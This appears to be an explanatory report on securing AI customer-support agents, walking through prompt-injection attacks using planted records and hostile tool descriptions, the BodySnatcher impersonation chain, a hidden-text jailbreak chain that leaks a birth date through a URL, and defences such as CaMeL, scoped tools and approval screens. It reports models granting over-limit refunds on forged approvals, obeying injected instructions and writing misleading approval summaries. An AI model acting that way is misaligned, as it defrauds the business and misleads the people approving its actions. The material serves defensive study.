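A dishonest customer may be more likely to succeed if false records support the story. In one of the DTap tests, a customer asked for a small store credit because an order was late. The attacker had planted notes in the order and the support case saying that managers had approved a large credit. Gemini 3 Pro granted $325, which was $225 over the limit, and cited the approval. It could have looked up the limit, but treated the note as an exception to it. Claude Opus 4.6 refused. A customer could plausibly write in an order's note field, but would normally need to exploit another weakness to forge an internal case note. In the attack that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire described, the forged approval for a $4,200 refund was quoted text in an email.

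Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared attacks that used one channel with attacks that used several. The success rates are averages over eight combinations of model and framework, and they cover all six types of harm, not only fraud. Direct attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when they used only the customer's message and 62.5% when they also used planted records. Adding hostile tool descriptions didn't raise the rate further. Indirect attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time with planted records alone, 33.3% with hostile tool descriptions alone and 42.2% with both.

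Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code resisted every indirect attack that used only planted records or only tool descriptions, but 5.4% of attacks that used both succeeded. A company that tested the two channels separately would have found no weakness in the model. Against Gemini 3 Pro, attacks through tool descriptions alone always succeeded, while those that used both channels succeeded 81.1% of the time. The lower rate may reflect harder tasks rather than any protection from the planted records, because the benchmark assigns each task a particular attack, so the two groups contain different tasks.

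## Attack chains that cross several components

In an attack chain, an attacker exploits a sequence of weaknesses in different components to reach a goal that no single weakness would allow. The combined attacks in the DTap tests were simple chains, but they all relied on giving the language model hostile text. In the most fully documented chain in support software, the attacker didn't have to trick the language model.

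### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is a chatbot that uses a classifier to choose among fixed workflows. Companies can connect programs such as Slack to it through an API. In October 2025, Costello of AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could use this API to create their own administrator account. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

The attack combined four weaknesses:

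1. A program that connects to the API has to present a secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow had added new connections for AI agents and given them the same secret at every customer. Anyone who had it could send messages to any company where these connections were active.
2. The system then had to decide which user each message came from. The new connections accepted an email address as sufficient proof, with no second check.
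3. A request could name its own workflow, which skipped intent detection. Costello named an internal workflow that runs AI agents. ServiceNow's users generally believed that an agent could run only in a channel where someone had deployed it, but this workflow ran any active agent the user had permission to use.
4. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table of the database, including the tables of users and their roles.

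Posing as an administrator, Costello asked the agent to create a user and make that user an administrator. The second step required the new user's ID, which an attacker would not have seen because the replies went to a web address the attacker couldn't read. Costello therefore asked for both steps in one message, since the agent had the ID of the user it had just created. He then reset the new user's password on the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

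The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't see the question, but he waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The system accepted this as approval because it had already misidentified him as the administrator. The confirmation step might have stopped the agent from acting on a misunderstood request from a real administrator, but it didn't protect against impersonation.

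| Weakness | What it allowed alone | What it added to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shared by all customers | Sending messages as an unknown outsider | Access to the chatbot |
| Accounts linked by email address | Nothing without the secret | The identity of any user |
| Request that named the workflow | Running agents that the user already had permission to use | An agent with an administrator's permissions |
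| Agent that could create any record | Creating records by chat that an administrator could already create by hand | A new administrator account |

Together, the first two weaknesses let an attacker send a message to a company's support staff in an administrator's name, but not read the reply. Costello considered them relatively minor by themselves, which may understate the danger. In his own example, the message asked staff to create an account for a contractor, and an attacker wouldn't need to read a reply for that to work.

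A real administrator might give the agent the same instruction, and it contained nothing for a prompt-injection filter to detect. A model that resisted every known injection would have carried it out too. As in the Meta case, the main fault was what the system accepted as proof of identity. The language model mattered because it could turn one sentence into a series of database changes, whereas the older chatbot could follow only the paths its developers had written.

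Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install an update. The Hacker News gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni, which has a commercial interest in the problem, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

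The official records describe only parts of the chain. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* describes how an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent but not the shared secret or the linking by email address. Someone who counts incidents by such labels would see one permissions problem and miss the combination of weaknesses.

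### A privacy leak in four stages

In other chains, the attacker does have to manipulate the model. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, attacked ChatGPT without access to its code, system prompt or the model's internal workings. They assumed that the chatbot's memory held private information about the victim and that the attacker controlled only a web page. The victim found the page through a search engine and asked the chatbot to summarize it.

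The attack had four stages:

1. The page looked harmless in a browser but contained hidden text that the chatbot could read.
2. The hidden text was a prompt injection that replaced the victim's task with the attacker's.
3. The chatbot often refuses direct requests to leak personal data, so the injection sent it to a second page containing a jailbreak.
4. The chatbot put the victim's date of birth into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. The server's log then contained the date.

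The researchers measured a success rate only for the second stage. Their injection technique presents the conversation so far as a worked example, then gives the attacker's task as the one to complete. It succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). An older technique, in which the attacker pretends the original task is already finished, succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%).

| Stage | Evidence | Success rate |
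|---|---|---|
| Hide the text from the victim | Demonstration | Not measured |
| Replace the victim's task | 168 attempts on ChatGPT 5.3 | 72% |
| Get past the refusal with a jailbreak | Demonstration on ChatGPT 5.2 | Not measured |
| Send the date to the attacker | Demonstration on ChatGPT 5.2 | Not measured |

Yang and colleagues published one demonstration of the complete chain, using an invented date of birth. The server log shows three requests from the chatbot within five seconds, the last containing the date. This proves that the chain could work on a deployed product but not how often it would. Assuming that the 72% injection success rate from ChatGPT 5.3 also applies to ChatGPT 5.2, the whole chain would succeed about 36% of the time if the later stages worked half the time after a successful injection, and about 7% of the time if they worked one time in ten.

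The 72% may not apply elsewhere either. All the prompts were in Korean, small changes in tone affected the results, and the attacker knew in advance that the victim would ask for a summary. An attacker targeting a shop's support system can be less sure what a customer will ask, although employees who request ticket summaries all day are fairly predictable.

### How failure rates combine

Suppose three checks stand between a hostile message and an improper refund at the kitchen shop. In separate tests, the input filter misses 30% of hostile messages, the language model obeys 40% of them, and an employee approves 50% of the resulting refunds. If the three fail independently, the chance that one attempt gets past all of them is:

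$$0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.06$$

A 6% success rate may sound tolerable, but an attacker can try again. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^{50} \approx 0.95$$

The 6% is too low if the same messages get past every check. In the worst case, every message that the filter misses also gets past the model and the employee, and a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The rate can't be higher, because the filter stops the other 70%. It could be zero if the employee catches every refund that the first two checks let through. The three separate results are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 30%, however accurately the shop measured them.

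To find the actual rate, the shop has to test each check on the attacks that got past the previous ones:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F) \times P(M \mid F) \times P(E \mid F, M)$$

*F*, *M* and *E* stand for failures of the filter, the model and the employee. The vertical bar means "given that", so *P(M | F)* is the share of messages missed by the filter that the model obeys. If that share is 80%, and the employee approves 90% of the resulting refunds, the chain succeeds 21.6% of the time.

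It is reasonable to assume that checks fail independently when they use different evidence. For example, someone who breaks into a customer's mailbox can read a one-time code, but the break-in doesn't change how much of the order the shop has already refunded. Checks that share a source tend to fail together. A filter and a reply model built on the same language model may misread the same sentence, and an employee who sees only the model's summary of a complaint will probably accept the same false story as the model. In the BodySnatcher attack, the confirmation depended entirely on the identity check, so once the identity check failed, the confirmation was certain to fail too.

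A similar question arises about repeated attempts. They are roughly independent if the attacker changes the wording each time and the model's answers vary. A flaw in ordinary code behaves differently. If the orchestrator never checks who owns an order, the attack works every time, and if it does check, the attack never works. A figure such as 6% then expresses the shop's uncertainty about whether the flaw exists, and 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts under each combination of assumptions:

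| | Attempts are independent | Every attempt has the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks fail independently | 95% | 6% |
| Failures coincide completely | Almost 100% | 30% |

The shared secret at ServiceNow also meant that an attacker who obtained it once could use it against every affected customer. If each customer had had its own secret, the attacker would have had to steal each one separately.

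Attackers who learn from failures can do better than any of these figures suggest. If an attacker can tell which check stopped a message and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones, they can solve one check at a time. With the independent failure rates above, they would then need about six attempts on average instead of 17. Zenity's four emails to the Copilot Studio agent progressed in this way. Limiting attempts helps but isn't enough by itself, because five independent attempts with a 6% chance of success each still have a 27% chance of at least one success.

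### Why separate tests miss chains

Companies often divide a support system between teams, and each team tests its own component assuming the others work. The kitchen shop's "correct my details" workflow could pass three such reviews. The classifier's team knows that an impostor can reach the workflow with a false story about a typo, but rates this as a minor routing error. The workflow's team leaves out the identity check because only customers with typos are supposed to reach it. The account team sends password-reset links to whatever address is on file, assuming another team verified it. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, but together they let the impostor take over the account.

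A test can also leave out the components that make an attack serious. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk score based on questions that testers put to a chatbot from outside. The score covers harm to the company, the user and third parties, and gives more weight to failures that are easy to cause. The paper deliberately excludes tool permissions, plugin design and the handling of the chatbot's output. That makes sense for a chatbot that only talks, but if the kitchen shop used the score for its own system, it could get a reassuring result without anyone having tested `issue_refund`.

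### What NIST and OWASP cover

NIST is writing guidance on securing AI systems, but it divides the guidance by type of AI. The project, called COSAiS until October 2026 and now COSIS, adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls into "overlays" that select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system.

The kitchen shop would need at least three of NIST's overlays, but the project page has only one draft, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. This January 2026 outline covers predictive AI, and its examples are machine maintenance and job applications. NIST says only that organizations with different types of AI can use the overlays together. None of the five planned volumes, including the introduction, is about combined systems. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, but the project page, last updated on October 20, lists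 neither. The complete series is due in 2027 if resources allow.

This gap is less serious than it sounds, because the overlays assume that an organization already applies NIST's general controls to its systems. The outline also proposes controls that would help against some chains. It suggests giving each service a unique identity, unlike ServiceNow's common secret, and lists penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, as a possible addition. But it doesn't explain how to assess cases where a generative model acts on a wrong label from a predictive model. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST expects organizations to adopt only the suggestions they need.

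OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has two lists for AI. One ranks ten risks for language-model applications, and its latest edition came out in August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the other in December 2025, and it covers systems that plan and act. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the language-model list treats the model as a component, while the agentic list treats it as an actor, and OWASP says that neither is complete on its own.

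The table matches weaknesses in a support system with the closest entries, with their positions in brackets:

| Weakness | Language-model list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile review changes what the model does | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack (1) |
| The agent has a tool it doesn't need | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse (2) |
| One credential works for every customer's account | Excessive agency (3) | Identity and privilege abuse (3) |
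| A reply runs as code in the browser | Improper output handling (10) | No close match |
| An employee approves a harmful action on the agent's word | Misinformation (7) | Human-agent trust exploitation (9) |
| One error sets off others in connected systems | No separate entry | Cascading failures (8) |
| A small intent classifier picks the wrong workflow | No close match | No close match |

The shop needs both lists, but neither covers the intent classifier. If a language model does the routing, though, the misinformation entry applies because it includes wrong outputs that drive an automated workflow.

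The entry on cascading failures comes closest to describing a chain. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early draft of that entry by Henderson and Nagpal, describes how prompt injection and excessive agency can combine to spread an error through connected systems without human review. In one example, a planning agent wrongly concludes that the finance department has approved mass refunds, and a second agent pays thousands of them. In BodySnatcher, by contrast, the attacker chose each step and the AI agent followed instructions, so no error spread from agent to agent.

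OWASP's 2026 ranking is also weaker evidence about chains than its use of incident data might suggest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The incidents counted for one-quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach the databases. This is plausible, but companies may also fail to notice injections, and a chain may be listed under another of its weaknesses, as with BodySnatcher.

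Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, ranking similarly by vote and by incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can reach. In BodySnatcher, the model worked as intended but the identity check in the ordinary software around it failed, which suggests that companies should assume this software will sometimes be fooled too.

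### A test from the channel to the database

A whole-system test sends a request through the channel customers use, then checks what changed in the database. The kitchen shop can run it on a copy of its system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. Before starting, the testers list results that must never occur, such as a customer's email address changing without entry of the code sent to the old address, or the shop paying a refund to someone who didn't place the order.

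Suppose the test has two customers, Ana and Ben. Ben logs in and asks the chatbot to correct a spelling mistake in an email address, but gives Ana's account number. The testers attach an identifier to his message and record what passes at each hand-off:

- the text that the filter and the classifier each received
- the intent, its confidence score and the tools that routing offered
- the account number and the new address in the tool call
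- the credential that the orchestrator attached
- Ana's record before and after.

If Ana's address has changed, the system has failed, even if the chatbot told Ben it couldn't help. The log shows which component first accepted the false claim and which later ones could have stopped it. Without it, the shop might correct the classifier but fail to add the missing ownership check.

Finding an attack that gets past every check can take a long time, so the testers can also cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. Henderson and Nagpal recommend it for seeing how errors spread, along with automatic checks wherever an agent passes something to another agent or a tool. The testers replace the output of one component with a bad one and see whether another component prevents the harm:

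| Deliberate fault | What should prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| The filter accepts every message | Limits on what each tool can do |
| The classifier always returns "correct my details" | `change_email` itself demands the code |
| An old ticket contains a false refund approval | The orchestrator checks the refund policy |
| The model requests a refund on another customer's order | The orchestrator checks who owns the order |
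| An employee approves everything | The payment code enforces the refund limit |

Next, they introduce two faults at once. The shop has 10 hand-offs, so there are 10 single faults and 45 pairs, or 55 tests for each forbidden result. If a single fault can send a refund to the wrong person, the shop has only one effective check against it, however many components the message passes through. Fault injection shows which combinations are dangerous, but the shop still needs tests with realistic attacks to estimate how likely they are.

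A missing check in code shows up in one run, but flaws that depend on the language model may take many runs to appear. If an attack chain succeeded 6% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance that 50 independent attempts all failed. Fifty attempts without a success are therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 6%, but weak evidence that it is below 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

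The testers should try every way into the system, including requests that the chat window would never send. At ServiceNow, one API required an account to reach the workflow for running agents, but the chatbot's API let an outsider reach it without one. A test that used only the chat window, or only the protected API, would have missed the flaw. The shop should also repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool, a channel or a permission, because ServiceNow's flaw arose when the company connected new AI agents to an existing chatbot.

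The shop may not be able to copy a supplier's component or get permission to attack it. In a test, it can replace the component with a small program that returns the worst output the real one could produce, then check that its own code still refuses the refund.

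## Designs that limit the damage

A company can design its system as if an attacker already controls the language model and chooses every tool call. If those calls still can't do serious harm, the company doesn't depend on the model to recognize attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that simulates this kind of attacker. Researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly into an agent's run, without trying to persuade the model to make them, so the outcome depended mainly on the software that checked the calls.

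The kitchen shop would fail such a test, because its orchestrator runs any correctly formatted call with a credential that works for every customer.

### Moving authority out of the conversation

In a safer version, the model supplies only values that the customer is free to choose, and the shop's code supplies or checks the rest:

| Tool | The model supplies | The code supplies or checks | The tool's credential allows |
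|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Order number | The order belongs to the logged-in account | Reading orders |
| `issue_refund` | Order number, amount | Ownership, deadline and amount left to refund | Refunds to the original payment card |
| `change_email` | New address | Account ID from the login session, code sent to the old address | Changing an email address |

The model can no longer name an account, because the new `change_email` has no `account_id` argument. The refund tool applies the shop's policy before it pays:

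```
order = find_order(order_id)
refuse if order.account_id is not session.account_id
refuse if today is after order.delivered + 30 days
refuse if amount <= 0
refuse if amount > order.paid - order.refunded
pay(order.original_card, amount)
```

This code would pay the refund requested on June 18 for order 48213 and refuse the other two requests from that day, which break the policy. It also has to lock the order record while it runs. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass before the shop recorded either refund.

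The email change needs more care if an attacker controls the model. The model might submit a different address from the one the customer requested, and the customer might then type the code into the chat as usual. The message to the old address should therefore include the new address, and the code should work only for that change.

Sending the code to the address on file would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. Session-based checks wouldn't have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the system mistook the attacker for an administrator. A narrower tool would still have helped, because an agent that could create only support tickets couldn't have created an administrator account.

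A phone line can follow the same principle without a login. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) simulates a utility company's billing line, where callers give an account number, a name and one other detail. The account tools don't work until a verification tool has matched all three, and after three failures the caller can't try again. Later tool calls use the verified account and ignore any account number the model supplies. The third detail can be as weak as a postal code, so an impostor may still pass, but the model can't skip the check or switch to another account afterwards.

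Such rules can be short. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the 16 retail tools of tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, with 17 rules in 97 lines of code. Among other things, the rules require that the customer is authenticated and owns the order, that the agent has read the order's status before changing the order, and that the customer has confirmed the change.

Even with these checks, an attacker who controls the model can make it refund a buyer for an undamaged kettle, repeat a forged policy or write a phishing message like the one in Bunq's app. The shop needs other measures against harmful replies and harmful actions that fall within the customer's own permissions.

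### Intent labels that can only remove tools

The intent classifier can add protection to this design if its label only takes tools away. The rule is:

$$T_{\text{available}} = T_{\text{customer}} \cap T_{\text{intent}}$$

*T* stands for a set of tools. The customer's set contains everything the shop's fixed rules allow that person to use, and the intent's set contains what the predicted workflow needs. The model gets only the tools that appear in both. A wrong label then has limited consequences:

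| Request | Wrong label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a cracked kettle | Order status | The refund tool is missing, so the system has to ask again or transfer the customer |
| Delivery date | Refund | The refund tool is available unnecessarily, but its checks still apply |
| An impostor's email change | "Correct my details" | The email tool is available, but it still demands the code |

The first error delays an honest customer. The second weakens the protection against planted text, since malicious text in a delivery note could now trigger a refund on that customer's order. Neither error gives anyone access to another account.

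*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. For each request, the system creates a short-lived certificate listing the actions and records that the request justifies. It derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message, so an instruction in an attachment can't add a tool. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the first certificate allows only reading. The system issues a second one for deletion after the user chooses a record.

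Zhu and Wang tested the system with three open-weight models. In 198 hostile or ambiguous trials, the system carried out no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In a separate test, the models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records or limits in only 18% to 58%. A shop should therefore use the model's predicted action type to select tools, and take amounts and deadlines from its database.

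The system was also frustrating to use. None of the 108 ordinary trials finished without review, and only 36 got as far as a draft. According to a recalculation from the recorded runs, stricter checks would have eliminated the unsafe drafts but reduced the share of ordinary trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which an agent's role sets the upper limit on its permissions and each task gets a smaller set. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a language model proposes temporary permissions, and ordinary code checks them before any action takes effect.

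### Six patterns for agents that read untrusted text

Even after some tools are removed, planted text can still influence how an agent uses the rest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to separate such text from an agent's actions. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

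| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Which listed action runs, through the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
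| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimization | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The earlier step, in which the model chose what to look up |

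Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot. The chatbot can answer questions about products and policies, file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations.

Their threat model assumes that the chatbot retrieves only internal documents, not product reviews, so planted text is rated a low risk. Having the customer log in, or limiting the session to their data, addresses requests about other people's orders. The remaining attacks come through the customer's own message. A stranger might trick the customer into pasting a prompt that sends the customer's data out through a link or image. A user might also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

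Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs. The first puts a topic classifier in front of the chatbot to reject questions unrelated to furniture. The classifier rarely hinders honest customers, but an attacker can combine a furniture question with an unrelated one, and the classifier has to accept or reject both together.

The second design is an action selector with a list of approved requests. Software compares the customer's message with the list and runs the closest match if it is similar enough. An attacker may be able to disguise a message as an approved request, but every request on the list should be safe to run. However, the system rejects reasonable requests its developers didn't foresee.

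The third design, context minimization, lets the model summarize or format the result of a lookup. If a customer asks about sofas and adds an instruction to put their data into a link, the model first turns the message into a product search. The software then deletes the message, including the instruction, and the model writes its reply from only the search and its results. The reply can't take into account anything the search left out, such as a remark about a narrow staircase.

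Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the second and third designs as the suitable ones for this chatbot. They consider keeping it on topic the largest problem, which is reasonable if its tools do only what customers could already do on the website. That priority suits a shop poorly if its model decides on refunds, because a fraudulent refund request is on topic. The assumption about internal documents also needs checking, because Kaya and colleagues found that some shop chatbots read customer reviews.

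### CaMeL and tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns with labels on every piece of data. Suppose an employee asks the kitchen shop's assistant to email the customer in ticket 81 their delivery date. A planning model, which sees the request but not the ticket, writes a short program:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(81)
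order_id = reader("Find the order number", ticket.text)
order = get_order(order_id)
send_email(ticket.customer, order.delivery_date)
```

Here `reader` is a second model without tools. If the ticket contains an instruction to email every order to a stranger, the program stays the same, because the planning model never reads the ticket. But the hostile text could still make `reader` return another customer's order number.

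The labels address this second attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each label records the sources of a value and who may read it. Values calculated from other values keep this history. Before each tool call, CaMeL runs a policy, a small piece of code that inspects the arguments and their labels. In this example, the label on the delivery date would allow only the other customer to read it, so a suitable policy for `send_email` would block an email containing the date to the customer in ticket 81.

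CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, it can reject a plan that isolates a computer from the network without an approval step, and send the planning model a description of what to repair.

In published tests, CaMeL stops most planted instructions, but many tasks fail as a result. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

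The policies appear to cause much of this loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with policies on and about twice as many with them off. The paper's own agent completed roughly as many as CaMeL did without policies. All three papers present rivals to CaMeL, so their authors had little reason to tune it carefully.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. One of them helped design CaMeL, so they had an interest in its success. Without CaMeL, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced this to 0.2%, even without policies. In all the remaining attacks, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. An extension that passes such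 text through a separate channel reduced the rate to 0.0%.

In a separate test of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extension lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. Stronger models seem to write better programs in advance, so the reduction may keep shrinking as models improve.

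The extra computing can be modest. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fides, another system that tracks data, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model at every step with the full history.

CaMeL has a more basic limitation in customer service, because it treats the user's request as trusted. It can protect customers from a hostile review, but a dishonest customer writes the text that the planning model follows. The kitchen shop would still need the ownership and refund checks in its code.

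### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Filters and model training are easier to add to an existing system than a new architecture, and developers often report that these defenses stop nearly all attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 such defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. They used automated searches that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the wording, and they held a competition with more than 500 participants.

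| Defense against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
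| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The defenses had looked much stronger against fixed lists of attacks. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, attackers' success rates were as low as 1% against the first two defenses, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A company that tests a filter only on published attacks may therefore learn almost nothing about how well it would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

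The attackers had advantages that a customer in a chat window normally lacks. They could use large amounts of computing power, and they could see the filters' verdicts and confidence scores. The rates show that these defenses can fail, but they don't measure how often that would happen in a shop. But human participants often had only limited feedback, and they still collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of defenses and scenarios, where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

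Newer models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction, even without CaMeL. They warn that this does not mean it is immune to attacks in general, and cite a large test in which at least some adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The kitchen shop could also use a filter's warnings to slow down an account that keeps sending suspicious messages. It should not treat a filter's approval of a message as a reason to give a tool more authority.

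### What a human approver sees

Many companies have a person approve important actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the full invoice data. The request looked harmless because both the tool and the recipient were permitted.

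Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

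More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Staff in a real shop would see mostly routine requests and far fewer attacks, so they might become less careful than the volunteers, who faced an attack every second time.

These results also assume that the screen is accurate. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, the attacker influences the approval request through text that the agent reads. The attacker may push the dangerous part out of view with harmless padding or lead the agent to write a misleading summary. The two-part email has a similar effect, because the employee and the model read different messages.

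In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) propose building the approval screen from the pending action. Their system, made for agents that operate a web browser, reads the actual recipient and amount from the form about to be submitted and displays them outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. Before sending the form, it checks again that nothing has changed. Across five models and 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it.

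The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, and the system wrongly blocked none. But a program stood in for the human approver, so the experiment by Irshad and colleagues tested only whether the screen showed the right action. A shop also needs people to notice when there is a problem, which Hossain and colleagues tested.

Approval also takes time. If the kitchen shop received 500 refund requests a day and an employee spent 33 seconds on each, the checks would take 4.6 hours. If only the largest 5% needed approval, they would take about 14 minutes. The code can enforce ordinary limits on the rest, which gives employees more time to check expensive claims, such as by studying the photo of a broken mixer.

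### Do strict designs bring back rigid menus?

Companies replaced fixed menus with language models because customers ask for things in ways that developers don't foresee. One objection to strict designs is that they bring back the limits of the old menus with a more expensive model.

Some measurements support this objection. AgentDojo's tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs at the start and disables all the others. In *The Same Zero* (2026), it reduced successful attacks on a banking agent from 4.3% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. For most companies, that loss would outweigh the added security. The kitchen shop should see a smaller drop in completed tasks if it chooses the tools for each workflow by hand, because it knows in advance what a refund requires.

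Checking each action against rules as it happens can even improve service. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested FORGE, a system that compares each proposed tool call with written rules and the events that led to it, on the airline and retail tasks of tau²-bench. If FORGE blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

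| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail tasks completed in all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

These are averages for three models. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median check took less than a millisecond, and tasks took at most 7% longer.

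The simulated customers sometimes make false claims, but the test mainly measures good service, so its results are weak evidence of how well a system resists determined fraud. Some of the airline rules also depend on the stated reason for canceling, which a customer can lie about.

FORGE interfered more with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, where its rules restricted how information could move between tools. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% when there was no attack. Palumbo and colleagues' two results suggest that the amount of interference depends on the type of work. An airline or a shop can write down which refunds and cancellations it permits, and an agent that follows these rules gives better service, but a general office assistant has to combine emails, files and web pages in ways nobody can list beforehand. *Kairos* reports a similar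 contrast. Its protections raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 59.8% to 69.5% on AgentDojo, but lowered it from 55.5% to 37.1% on more open-ended tasks.

The kitchen shop's customers can still describe a broken kettle in their own words, ask several questions at once and change their minds, because the checks apply only to the refund. However, the checks can't make exceptions. An employee may accept a late return from a customer who was in the hospital when the 30-day deadline passed, but an automated date check would reject it, so the system needs a way to transfer such cases to an employee.

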